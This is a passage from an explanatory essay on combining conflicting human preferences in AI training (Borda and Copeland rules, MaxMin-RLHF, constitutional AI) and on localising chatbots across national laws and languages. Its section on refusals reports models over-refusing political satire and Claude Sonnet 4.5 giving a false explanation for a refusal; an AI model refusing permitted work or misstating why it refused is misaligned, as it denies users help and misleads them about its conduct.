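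Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a reward model fitted to raters' choices between pairs of replies ranks the replies by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each reply by adding up the shares of raters who prefer it to each of its rivals. The proof assumes that data is unlimited, that every pair is compared equally often, and that the reward model can give any reply any score.

| Reply | Support against A | Support against B | Support against C | Sum |
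|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, blunt satire | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| B, gentle satire | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| C, refusal | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.4 |

B wins, although A beats each rival by 60 to 40. B makes up the difference because everyone prefers it to a refusal.

Solving the Bradley–Terry equations for this case gives scores of about 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for C. These scores predict that 42% of raters prefer A to B, but 60% do. Giving A, B and C one score each cannot reproduce all three results, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C by an enormous margin, and A only slightly higher than C.

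The last stage of training magnifies the gap. Suppose the chatbot starts by writing the three replies equally often. If training follows the scores weakly, the chatbot then writes B about 51% of the time and A about 38%. If training follows them ten times as strongly, it writes B about 95% of the time and A about 5%.

Gentle satire may well be the best reply here. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that the Borda rule rewards broadly acceptable replies and marks down polarising ones, though critics say it favours bland ones. But the developer reached this compromise by accident, and small changes in procedure would undo it. If the developer never offered raters a refusal, the blunt sketch (A) would beat the gentle satire (B) by 0.6 to 0.4. If the developer instead added three paraphrases of A, and raters were evenly split among the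 four versions, each version would score 2.7 and B would score 2.6. Language models produce such near-duplicates all the time. The paper describes one remedy, which is to give less weight to replies that closely resemble others, but someone then has to define resemblance.

Cleaning the data can also change the winner. Halpern and colleagues say that many prominent projects reduce several raters' votes to one majority label before training. This amounts to switching to Copeland's voting rule, which counts head-to-head victories. A has two, B has one and C has none, so the chatbot learns blunt satire. Other developers discard comparisons on which raters disagree, which Bao and colleagues criticise for teaching models a consensus that doesn't exist. If a developer kept only pairs with at least 70% agreement, the comparison between B and C would be the only one left, and the chatbot would learn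 nothing about blunt satire.

Real reward models can't score every reply independently, because they have to generalise from features that replies share. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that such a model can rank one reply above another even when every rater prefers the other. The proof doesn't establish how often this happens.

### Counting how much people care

Now suppose the developer offers only A and C and can somehow measure how satisfied each group would be on a scale from 0 to 1.

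| Reply | Majority (60%) | Minority (40%) | Average | Worse-off group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, blunt satire | 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 |
| C, refusal | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.44 | 0.2 |

A rule that maximises average satisfaction selects the blunt sketch, but one that protects the worst-off group selects the refusal, because that group's satisfaction is then 0.2 instead of 0.

Comparisons between replies can't show which one has the higher average satisfaction. If the majority's satisfaction with C, the refusal, were 0.9 instead of 0.2, they would still vote for A and the split would stay 60–40. But C's average would rise to 0.86, well above A's. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method that uses only anonymous comparisons can always rank replies correctly by average satisfaction, however many comparisons it uses.

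A developer can get around this by collecting more information from each rater. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that two comparisons per rater, instead of one, are enough to identify the types of rater and how common each type is, if preferences have a fairly simple structure. The time a rater takes to choose can also indicate how strongly they feel.

Protecting the worst-off has its own drawbacks. The rule doesn't account for group size, so if the minority made up 1% of the population, it would still lead to the refusal, even though the blunt sketch would average 0.99 and the refusal 0.21. The rule also rewards groups that exaggerate their distress. A developer that uses it therefore first has to decide which objections deserve weight.

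### Training for the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, turned this rule into a training method:

1. Assign each rater to whichever of several reward models best predicts that rater's choices.
2. Refit each reward model to its own raters, and repeat both steps until the groups settle.
3. Score the chatbot's current replies with every reward model and find the group with the lowest score.
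4. Adjust the chatbot slightly in that group's favour, then go back to step 3.

The chatbot can vary its replies, so the method may produce a mixture of them. With only A and C available, writing the sketch 37.5% of the time would give each group an average of 0.5, which is better for the worse-off group than always refusing. Users could get around a refusal by asking again, so always writing a gentle sketch would be a more practical compromise.

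The researchers first showed that a single reward model can predict a minority's choices poorly. When two simulated groups were the same size, the model predicted 67% of one group's choices and 70% of the other's. When one group was ten times as large as the other, it predicted 72% of the majority's choices and 42% of the minority's, which is worse than guessing.

The researchers then trained Tulu2-7B, a small open model, and compared its replies with those it gave before the training. Judged by each group's own standards, the MaxMin version won 57.5% and 60% of comparisons on one dataset. A version trained with a single reward model, on data split ten to one between the groups, won 55% and 45%. However, the researchers had drawn the raters for the clustering equally from both groups, so the fairer comparison is with a single reward model trained on equal groups, which won 56% and 52%. MaxMin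 still raised the win rate for the group that had done worse, and it didn't lower the other group's.

That result may not carry over to the founder sketch. GPT-4 both simulated the raters and judged the replies, and the test had only 50 prompts. In a smaller experiment, the majority wanted cheerful film reviews and the minority wanted short ones. Those preferences are compatible because a review can be both cheerful and short, but a chatbot can't satisfy both people who want a blunt sketch and people who want it to refuse.

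Chakraborty and colleagues also prove what they call an impossibility result. Under RLHF with one reward model, a group with distinctive preferences is served worse than it would be by a model tailored to it, and the minimum size of this gap grows as the group's share of the ratings shrinks. But no single model can match a tailored model for every group when the groups want incompatible things. This is also true of a model trained with MaxMin, which only changes which groups bear the loss.

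### Keeping the groups apart

A developer can instead keep a separate reward model for each group and decide later how to use them. Halpern and colleagues list several options: show users a range of replies, write a consensus statement, follow the user's stated preference, or pick a group's model at random each time. Small groups supply few comparisons, so their reward models will be less reliable. Sorting raters by nationality would also work poorly, because nationality explained little of the variation in offence ratings. Halpern and several of the same colleagues also propose a method that doesn't sort raters, but fits a small set of reward models whose combined choices reproduce the observed split among them.

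Separate reward models suit disagreements between users, such as whether advice should mention religion. They are less helpful to the founder's compatriots, who never used the chatbot and so have no say in what it writes for other people.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose keeping one reward model but having it predict a spread of scores for each reply. Blunt satire would get a wider spread than gentle satire, so the developer could see that raters disagree more about it. The developer could then train the chatbot on a score near the bottom of each spread, to avoid replies that some people strongly dislike.

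They tested this on data in which some raters had been told to choose the more helpful reply and others the less harmful one. Given prompts designed to trick a chatbot, an ordinary reward model preferred the harmful reply 25% of the time. A cautious version of the new model did so 13% of the time, and its accuracy in judging helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. Such caution makes sense for dangerous instructions, but the test judged each reply by the lowest 1% of its spread of scores. If a chatbot were trained that way on political comedy, a very small group could veto almost any joke.

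Modular Pluralism, a 2024 method, splits the chatbot into several models. As Jo describes it, smaller models each simulate a community, and a main model combines what they write. The developer weights each community by its size to match the population's spread of opinion. For the founder question, one model might write as a devoted citizen, another as an emigrant and a third as a neighbour. A developer could add a community without retraining the main model, but would have to run several models for each answer. Jo objects that the method assumes each community model represents its community well, which is a strong assumption and hard to test. If the emigrant model learned mainly from angry online posts, the combined answer would include a stereotype of emigrants alongside real views.

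### Choosing a voting rule openly

Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, argue that developers should choose how to combine people's preferences instead of accepting whatever rule the mathematics of training implies. They draw on social choice theory, the study of how groups can turn individual preferences into collective decisions, and make three main proposals.

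- A jury ranks the same replies, and a stated voting rule merges the rankings before the developer trains the reward model.
- A model learns to predict how a person with given characteristics would rate a reply. The developer simulates a representative population and combines the predicted ratings by a stated rule, such as the average.
- The simulated population elects a reply, either during training, so that the chatbot can imitate the winner, or each time a user asks a question. It could also elect several replies, which the chatbot would present as a list.

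A jury takes more work than a single rater, because several people have to judge every set of replies. Simulated voters would reduce that work, but language models have portrayed national populations as too uniform, so a simulated vote on the founder could miss the dissidents. Conitzer and colleagues offer a research agenda and report no experiments. Their approach also requires the developer to pick a voting rule, and reasonable rules give different results for the sketch. Counting first choices or head-to-head victories selects A, while the Borda count selects B.

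Halpern and colleagues discuss another method, Nash learning from human feedback, which doesn't use a single score. It trains a chatbot whose replies raters would prefer to any other chatbot's at least half the time. If preferences form a cycle, the chatbot varies its replies instead of breaking the cycle arbitrarily. When raters' choices closely follow their satisfaction, its worst-case loss of average welfare is at most about half that of standard RLHF. But it would write the blunt sketch every time, because A beats both alternatives, so the 40% would get their last choice.

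### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Kenneth Arrow's theorem can make combining conflicting preferences look hopeless. As Conitzer and colleagues describe it, the theorem concerns methods that work for any set of individual rankings, produce a complete and consistent collective ranking, respect unanimous preferences, and decide between any two options using only how people rank those two. Arrow proved that, with three or more options, the only such method is a dictatorship.

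In the satire example, the winner switched from B to A when the developer removed the refusal, even though nobody changed their ranking of A and B. The Borda count therefore breaks the last condition, as does every ranking method that avoids giving some person or small group a dictator's power or a veto. This gives whoever draws up the list of replies influence over the result. The developer can limit this influence by fixing the list in advance and publishing it.

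Arrow's theorem applies only to rankings, and it doesn't show that all methods are equally bad or that none is fair. A developer that knew how much each person cared, on a scale that meant the same for everyone, could maximise the average or protect the worst-off without contradicting the theorem. Such a scale is hard to get, because one person's 0.8 may mean the same as another's 0.5.

Another theorem, which Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved separately in the 1970s, implies that every reasonable voting rule sometimes rewards people for misreporting their preferences. If the 60% pretended to like refusals more than gentle satire, B's total would fall from 1.4 to 0.8, C's would rise to 1.0, and A would win with 1.2. The theorem doesn't show that raters will find these opportunities. Scattered paid raters who don't know one another's views would struggle to exploit them, but a government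 that organised thousands of volunteers might succeed.

When people give numerical ratings, some rules for combining them are harder to manipulate than others. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, three raters honestly give a reply 3, 6 and 6 out of 10. If the first rater reports 0 instead, the average drops from 5 to 4, but the median stays at 6. But the median would not protect the minority in the satire case, because if 60% of raters give blunt satire a 1 and 40% give it a 0, the median is 1.

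### Rules written by the public

Written rules are easier to inspect and dispute than raters' choices. In constitutional AI, as Conitzer and colleagues explain, a developer writes a list of principles and trains the model on it in two stages. In the first stage, the model drafts a reply and repeatedly revises it to fit principles picked from the list, and the developer trains the model on the final version. In the second, another model reads pairs of replies and some of the principles, and estimates which reply fits them better. The developer then trains a reward model on those estimates instead of on human choices.

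In Collective Constitutional AI, a project by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, members of the public supplied the principles for this process. OpenAI's collective alignment work instead asked the public about rules the company had already written.

Public rules don't remove the problem of conflicting preferences. Halpern and colleagues note that a constitution is itself made by combining people's views. Its principles can also conflict, as when one allows political satire and another forbids demeaning nations. During revision, the sketch may become sharper or gentler depending on which principle is applied last. In the second stage, the model that compares replies makes the trade-off, and a single score again hides it.

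Voting on rules one by one can produce a contradictory list, a problem Conitzer and colleagues mention in general terms. This could happen, for example, if the public split into three equal groups.

| Group | Should chatbots satirise any politician on request? | Is the founder still a politician? | Should chatbots satirise the founder on request? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satirists | Yes | Yes | Yes |
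| Traditionalists | Yes | No, a national symbol | No |
| Cautious voters | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each group is consistent, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. A developer could avoid this by having people vote on complete sets of rules, or by asking them to discuss the conflict and vote again.

Public input is still worth having, because a published rule gives the founder's compatriots something specific to challenge. Its value to them depends on who takes part, since a sample drawn only from the user's country might represent that country perfectly but include nobody who grew up in the founder's country.

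### Preferences that the data cannot show

No aggregation method can recover a preference that raters never had the chance to express. If every candidate reply is a gentle sketch, nobody can learn from the ratings that 60% of people would choose a blunt one.

For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), Zhang, Milli and colleagues showed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India replies to everyday requests, written to express different values. Some replies were more traditional and others more secular, and some stressed security while others stressed self-expression. People's choices varied widely in every country. But the 21 language models tested nearly always gave secular, self-expressive replies in English, in a range that covered only 41% of people's scores.

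The 41% probably exaggerates the mismatch. The main analysis left out the times when people chose an ordinary reply from a Llama model, one of the four options. Each person's score for a pair of values also came from only about seven answers, while the models' scores averaged over many more requests, so chance would spread people's scores more widely than the models'.

The study's training experiment is more persuasive. When the researchers drew four replies independently from a model, on average only 15% of the sets contained a traditional reply. When they told a model to write four replies at once that "represent diverse values", the figure rose to 60%. Four methods of adapting a model to a particular set of values barely worked with the ordinary replies. With the varied replies, the three methods that retrained the model produced versions that beat the original in roughly 70% to 90% of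 comparisons. Varied replies from one model also worked better than ordinary replies from 21 models. An AI judge both chose the preferred replies and scored the results, so the experiment shows that models can learn these preferences but doesn't show whether people were happier with the results.

The team used this technique to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can test different voting rules on the same real disagreements.

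A 2026 competition, the PlurVA-LLM shared task, tested whether one system could make value judgements that fit China, Indonesia and Sri Lanka. *PlurVA-LLM-2026 Shared Task Track-1* (Kotalawala and Jayatilleke, 2026) describes one entry, a small Llama model trained on data from all three countries. Five Indonesian citizens had answered each Indonesian question. Training on the majority's answer gave 65.1% accuracy, while keeping all five votes as separate examples gave 68.9%. Keeping the votes also gave the model five times as many training examples, which may explain part of the gain. The competition scored one answer per question, so it didn't test whether the model had preserved minority views in the right proportions.

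Sri Lanka had the least data, but the shared model scored higher on Sri Lankan questions (87.3%) than a model trained separately for Sri Lanka (83.4%). Data from the other two countries may have helped the shared model learn the task itself.

Ordinary training can also favour some countries unintentionally. *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) compared small open models before and after each stage of training, using 245 survey questions that people in seven countries had answered. Preference tuning, the stage that includes RLHF, moved the models towards American opinion relative to opinion in Jordan, China and Nigeria. It made little difference to their position relative to Brazil, Germany and Australia.

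American raters can't be the whole explanation, because three of the four main chatbots were trained on GPT-4's preferences instead of people's. In Stanford HAI's *The Challenge of Aligning AI ChatBots* (2024), Ryan adds that the people who rate replies for English-language models are often from Southeast Asia, and that part of the rating process may be biased.

Bias can also enter before any rater compares two replies. Ryan and colleagues had the models guess a secret word from conversations between American, Indian or Nigerian speakers of English. Accuracy differed between the groups by about one percentage point before training and by up to 17 points afterwards. Most of the gap appeared during supervised fine-tuning, when the models learned from example answers. In one model, that stage raised accuracy by 29 points for American English, 20 for Nigerian and 15 for Indian.

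Checking only the reward model can also mislead, by suggesting a bias that the chatbot doesn't have. One reward model rated 99.4% of other countries more negatively than the United States, but the chatbot trained with it did not seem to pick up the bias. A developer checking whether training has biased its chatbot against the founder's country should therefore test the chatbot itself after every stage of training.

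## Adapting a model to countries, laws and languages

Even a model trained on preferences from many countries has to handle local laws and languages. One country may punish people for mocking its founder while the user's country protects such mockery, and the first country's language may make up only a small part of the training data. A developer can offer the same model everywhere, offer it with local settings, or leave each country to build its own.

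### Global, localised and national models

A single global model is the simplest to test, but it isn't culturally neutral. Pourdavood (2026), in *Does Claude’s Constitution Have a Culture?*, put 55 World Values Survey questions to Claude Sonnet 4, on subjects where countries disagree most. Claude's answers were closest to those of Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand, but on most questions they fell outside the range of all the surveyed countries.

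That last result sounds more extreme than it is, because it compares a model's single answers with national averages, which are rarely at the end of a scale. The study also didn't include a version of Claude trained without the constitution, so it can't show whether the constitution or the rest of the training produced these values.

OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) argues that few countries can build a leading model and that most want to adapt an existing one. The company is piloting a version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that includes the local curriculum and teaching methods. In its own consumer products, OpenAI allows localisation to change language or tone but not "the substance or balance of facts presented". If a law requires an omission, OpenAI must tell the user in each affected response what type of information is missing and why, and identify anything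 it has added.

Under these rules, a ChatGPT for the founder's country could use the local forms of polite address, but it could not omit the massacre without saying so. If the national curriculum denied that the massacre happened, the chatbot could not both teach the curriculum and keep the facts unchanged. This conflict probably won't arise in Estonia, but it might in the United Arab Emirates, where OpenAI is working with the Abu Dhabi company G42 on a version that fits the country's dialect, culture and laws, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Looks to Localize ChatGPT for UAE Market* (2026). OpenAI promises to disclose omissions only in products that it provides directly to consumers, so a ministry that built its own chatbot on the same model might not have to disclose them.

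Some countries have their own models. Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, offers an Arabic chatbot, and AI Singapore's SEA-LION models cover the languages of Southeast Asia. Swiss public institutions made Apertus, an open model trained on text in more than a thousand languages.

One reason to build such models is that global ones miss local customs. In an anecdote from Hitachi Vantara's *Why Countries Are Building Their Own ChatGPTs*, Leslie Teo of AI Singapore asked ChatGPT how best to eat durian. It recommended waiting a few days after the fruit falls, as Singaporeans do, although Thais tend to prefer it fresh. A Singaporean model for the whole region could easily make the same mistake.

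In *The Babelian Tower Of AI Alignment*, Nathan Gardels makes a broader case for separate models, arguing that societies' ideas of a good life are too different for one model to fit them all. He quotes Arthur Mensch, who runs the French AI company Mistral, as saying that French and American values "differ in subtle but important ways". Kai-Fu Lee, a Chinese AI entrepreneur, told Gardels that different cultural zones will censor different things.

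Lee treats a government's rules as if they expressed its people's values. Regulators wrote China's rules, so the rules don't show what Chinese readers would choose. A national model still faces disagreement within the country, since the founder's admirers and the victims' families both live there.

A model built in a country doesn't necessarily reflect that country's values either. In *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025), Luther and Brown compared eight models with national survey results. When they didn't specify a culture, most models were closest to the United States. Seven of the eight moved closer to a country when told to match it, but the models had trouble matching Japan and China, even though two of the eight came from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

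A national model doesn't necessarily make a country independent, either. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* examined products from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI that promise governments more control. It concluded that these products often rearrange a country's dependence on the companies instead of ending it.

### What governments require

China's Interim Measures on generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 4 requires generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibits content that incites subversion, undermines national unity or harms "the nation's image" (quoted in Pan and Xu, 2026, *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*). This comes close to making offence to a nation unlawful in itself.

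Article 17 requires providers of services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before release. In 2024, 238 services completed this filing. The regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, also audits how models answer political questions. Article 21 makes companies that break the rules liable to penalties under several other laws.

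The United States has used government purchasing to influence how AI models behave. On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which covers language models that federal agencies buy. In December, the Office of Management and Budget issued guidance on applying the order, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), which sets out two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires models to prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and to acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" and, according to GovExec (2025), not to manipulate answers "in favor of ideological dogmas".

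Under the guidance, agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their internal procedures and also had to review existing contracts. In May, the Department of Energy's *Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) required staff to include both principles in all new solicitations and orders for language models.

In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission took up the same concern outside government purchasing. *Chilling Political Dissent* (Calvert, 2026) reports that the agency asked for comments on a proposed policy statement about companies that secretly train models to give ideologically distorted answers to factual questions. Calvert considers the premise that companies do this speculative and thinks the real problem is censorship of political criticism.

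A developer can ignore the American order if it doesn't want federal contracts, but it can't lawfully offer a public chatbot in China without meeting the Measures. The two countries' rules also conflict. If an official in Beijing and one in Washington ask whether socialism is the best system for China, the same answer can't both uphold core socialist values and stay ideologically neutral. A company that wanted to serve both officials would need at least separate settings, and probably separate training.

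Pan and Xu looked for signs of the Chinese rules in models' answers by asking nine models 145 questions on Chinese politics, 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No model from outside China refused more than 3% of the time.

A shortage of uncensored Chinese text could explain some of this, so Pan and Xu also asked the questions in English. Chinese models still refused far more than the others, and the language of the question mattered less than the model's country of origin. The gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive topics, which suggests that the Chinese models weren't simply worse or more likely to refuse in general. ChatGLM, the least restrictive of the four, was the only one released before the Measures took effect, but its academic origins may also explain why it was less restrictive. Pan and Xu present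 the results as consistent with an effect of regulation, but not as proof of one.

The English results matter to people outside China. The Measures govern services for the public in mainland China, but a model trained to comply with them may have the same restrictions wherever people use it.

### Refusals that reach other countries

Even American models can apply foreign speech restrictions to American and European users. The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, tested this in March 2026 for its *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). It used ten models, most of which now have successors: Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Flash, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-R1 and V3.2, Grok 4 Fast, and Llama 4 Maverick.

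The Board chose five places that actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States). For each place it named four targets: a leader, the leader's office, an institution or ruling party, and the government as a whole. It then made seven requests about each target:

- a flyer criticising the target for a protest;
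- a satirical limerick;
- yes-or-no opinions on whether the target had done a good job, deserved support, or gave people good reasons to protest;
- an argument that violence against the target was justified;
- a limerick that depicted or endorsed such violence.

With five repetitions, this came to 14,000 requests, of which 13,524 produced usable responses. The table shows how often the models refused.

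| Request | Permissive places | Restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Critical flyer or limerick | 14% | 34% |
| Yes-or-no opinion | 41% | 41% |
| Violent satire or argument | 94% | 92% |

The difference was therefore specific to political criticism, and it varied between models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 16% of requests for critical material about permissive places and 59% of those about restrictive ones. For Llama 4 Maverick the rates were 0% and 30%, while Grok 4 Fast never refused. The report gives inconsistent figures for the Gemini, DeepSeek and GPT models, probably because someone swapped labels, so their rates are unreliable.

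Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a flyer against Donald Trump or King Charles III whenever it was asked, but always refused to write one against the Thai king, the Saudi crown prince or Xi Jinping. When it declined to criticise President Erdogan, it said it couldn't target particular world leaders and that this applied "to any political figure, regardless of country". Its flyers against Trump and Charles show that it did not follow this rule, but a user who saw only the refusal would probably have believed the explanation.

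Models cited the law in some refusals. Gemini 3 Pro declined to criticise the Thai king because of *lèse-majesté*, the offence of insulting a monarch. But the law can't be the whole cause, because the Claude models were also unusually cautious about Taiwan, which has strong protection for speech. Claude Opus 4.1 refused 82.5% of requests for critical material about Taiwan, compared with 47.5% for the other permissive places. These models may have learned which subjects people treat as sensitive, whether or not a law forbids criticism.

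The Board sent its requests from Australia and concluded that the models were extending foreign restrictions to a free country. *An Export We Don't Want*, an account of the project by Board member Suzor, draws the same conclusion. But the prompts never mentioned Australia, and a request that begins "There is a protest in Thailand" could easily come from someone in Bangkok who might go to prison for carrying the flyer. The limerick is a better test because it doesn't suggest that the user is about to join a protest. The models generally refused it less often.

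The models' opinions also showed concern for users' safety. The models more often advised against protesting in restrictive places, and 57% of the explanations for that advice mentioned risk, compared with 12% for permissive places. Warning someone about arrest is sensible, but refusing to write the flyer also denies help to people who have already weighed the risk or who face none.

### Answers that depend on the language

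A government can influence a model through its training data, without regulating the model or contacting its maker. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) describes how this happens. Where a government controls the press, much of the online text in the country's language repeats the government's views. Developers collect that text, and their models learn from it.

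The researchers first searched CulturaX, a public training dataset. About 3.1 million of its Chinese documents, or 1.64%, matched news that the Chinese state had scripted or material from a state-run app, about 41 times the rate for Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share was 24%. The researchers also gave commercial models the first half of distinctive state-media phrases. The models completed 3% to 10% of them correctly, which suggests that companies had not filtered all such text out of their training data.

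Waight and colleagues tested whether the text changes answers by giving a small open model, Llama 2, extra training on it. After as few as 6,400 documents, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's nearly 80% of the time. Scripted news had the largest effect, followed by other state media and then ordinary Chinese web text, so the change didn't come merely from more training on Chinese.

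*State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, the researchers' own summary in Good Authority, reports, for example, that the model called China an autocracy before the extra training and a democracy afterwards. The researchers caution that a model is especially sensitive to whatever it learned last, so the same text probably has less effect when mixed into a huge dataset.

Commercial models show the pattern this account predicts. Nine people compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in Chinese and English, without knowing which was which. They judged the Chinese answer more favourable to the Chinese government 75.3% of the time, but found no meaningful difference on questions unrelated to China. In an example from ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026), ChatGPT answered in English that China is not generally considered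 a democracy, and in Chinese that this depends on the definition.

The pattern extends beyond China. Across 37 countries, models gave more pro-government answers in the national language where the press was less free, and GPT-5.5 did the same in a repeat across 38 countries. This is only a correlation, since countries with a controlled press differ in other ways too. The researchers have no evidence that governments have deliberately tried to influence models, but expect some to do so.

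An experiment discussed earlier attributed geopolitical bias mainly to post-training, and both explanations could be right. A developer could leave scripted state news out of the training data, but in some languages that would remove much of the available text about the country's leaders. People from the founder's country might then get fewer official falsehoods but also less information.

The language of a conversation affects the manner of a model's replies as well as their political content. Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, covers 309,815 conversations in 20 languages with three Claude models. Claude labelled which of 339 values each reply expressed, and the researchers reduced the labels to four scales, such as warmth versus rigour. They adjusted for the task, the topic and the values users expressed.

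Claude was warmest in Hindi and Arabic, where it affirmed people's ideas and joked more. It was most rigorous in English and Russian, where it more often challenged assumptions and asked for evidence. It was most deferential in Arabic and most cautious in English. The four scales capture only 15% of the variation in values, and Claude may apply labels such as "warm" differently in different languages.

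Anthropic doesn't know what causes these differences or how many of them users want. Speakers of different languages expect different manners, but Anthropic points out that two people who ask about the same business plan in Hindi and Russian might come away with different views of its quality. OpenAI's rule that localisation may change tone but not the balance of facts does not rule this out, because a warm tone can make a weak plan seem sound without changing any facts.

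### Adapting to a stereotype

Pourdavood found that telling Claude the user's country changed how it framed its advice but hardly changed the values behind it. Pourdavood rewrote the survey questions as requests for advice and added a sentence saying that the user was writing from one of 12 countries. In one request, a father from a traditional family asked what to do after his son came out as gay.

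Whether this is a failure depends on the question. If the model advised the father to reject his son because many of his neighbours would do so, it could harm the son, who isn't part of the conversation. But if someone asks whether to turn down a job to live near ageing parents, advice that assumes independence comes first may impose one culture's priorities for no good reason. An average across 55 divisive questions doesn't distinguish between these cases.

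Another audit, *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026), found that models' advice did change a lot with the country label. It tested Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini on ten personal dilemmas, covering ten countries and seven languages. The advice was still more individualist than survey results from those countries, by an average of 0.76 points on the audit's scale. The gap was largest for Nigeria, at 1.85 points. The two studies used different questions and models, so they don't necessarily conflict.

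For Japan, the models made the opposite mistake. Their advice was 0.43 points less individualist than Japanese survey answers, because they relied on an old stereotype of a traditional society. Using the local language didn't reliably fix this. It made Claude's advice more collectivist and Gemini's more individualist, and didn't change GPT-5.4's.

Models may mention Japan too often as well as misunderstand it. *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?* (Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados, 2026) introduces a set of open questions about culture that don't specify a country. PulseAugur's summary of the paper reports that models showed a notable preference for Japanese culture, contrary to the usual expectation of a Western bias. The preference seemed to emerge during supervised fine-tuning, not pretraining. Mentioning a culture often doesn't show that a model represents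 it respectfully or accurately. A developer that localised a chatbot for the founder's country should ask people who live there whether it reflects their lives or a tourist's idea of them.

### Satire of a monarch

Suppose a kingdom jails people who insult its king. One of his subjects and a woman in Brisbane each ask the same chatbot for a limerick about the king's laziness.

The woman in Brisbane should get her limerick. She is breaking no law where she lives, and she had no say in the kingdom's laws. If the developer refused her because of those laws, the strictest government would decide what everyone could ask for. Defamation is still a crime in 160 countries, according to a UNESCO report cited by the Oversight Board. Many of them seldom enforce laws that protect officials from insult, but a developer that applied only the enforced ones worldwide would still have to refuse to satirize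 many rulers.

The king's admirers could object that the limerick may reach the kingdom, as the founder sketch reached the founder's country. If it does, the kingdom can act against people who publish it there. Social media companies already block some posts in one country while leaving them visible elsewhere, which restricts people much less than preventing anyone from writing them.

A developer that wants to treat the two users differently has to know where they are. An account's country or internet address is an imperfect guide, but it is better than language, since an exile in Brisbane may write in the language of the kingdom. The restriction should therefore be built into the local product rather than trained into the model. A model trained to protect the king will do so everywhere, and if people can download it, the developer can't later lift the restriction for users abroad.

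For the king's subject, the developer has four main options.

| Option | What the subject gets | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Comply without explanation | A vague refusal | He can't tell whether a law, a company policy or a fault caused it |
| Comply and disclose the omission | A refusal that names the law | He still gets no satire, and the kingdom may forbid the notice |
| State a falsehood the law requires | The official story, presented as fact | He has no reason to look for the truth |
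| Leave the market | No chatbot | He also loses its help with everything else |

The developer has some good reasons to comply with the ban on insulting the king. The kingdom could arrest the developer's local staff, and the subject's request may leave a record that puts him in danger. These reasons don't make the law just, and the Oversight Board considers laws against criticising the authorities incompatible with international human rights standards. The developer should therefore apply the law as narrowly as it can. It has no reason to refuse a limerick about the finance minister or a factual explanation of the ban.

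If a model has to refuse a request because of a country's restrictions, the user should be told why. The Board recommends a clear notice that identifies the country and the restriction, and OpenAI has promised something similar for ChatGPT. The developer, not the model, should write this notice and attach it whenever the restriction applies, because a model's explanation of its own refusal can be false, as when Claude cited an imaginary rule about world leaders.

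Disclosing that something was withheld works well when a user asks for a limerick, because he knows exactly what he didn't get. It is harder when he asks a factual question, such as whether the king helped to plan a coup. If the chatbot says "some information is unavailable", he learns very little, but "we have removed information about the king's part in the coup" reveals the answer and may break the law. A reasonable compromise is to tell him that the law restricts what the chatbot can say about the king and the coup. If even that is illegal, the chatbot can decline the whole question, which is better than giving a history of the coup with a hidden gap.

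A law that required the chatbot to deny the king's involvement would be much worse, because someone who gets a convincing falsehood, unlike someone who gets a refusal, doesn't know that he still needs an answer. In Pan and Xu's study, a Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist. The study can't show whether anyone intended that answer, but it does suggest that a model can restrict speech without giving more false answers. BaiChuan refused most often, but only 8% of its responses were completely inaccurate, compared with about 22% of DeepSeek's.

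The developer should refuse to tell the lie about the coup, as the floor proposal also requires, even if it then has to leave the country and millions of people lose reliable medical advice. Users can't tell which answers the government dictated, so each required lie gives them reason to doubt the other answers, including the medical ones.

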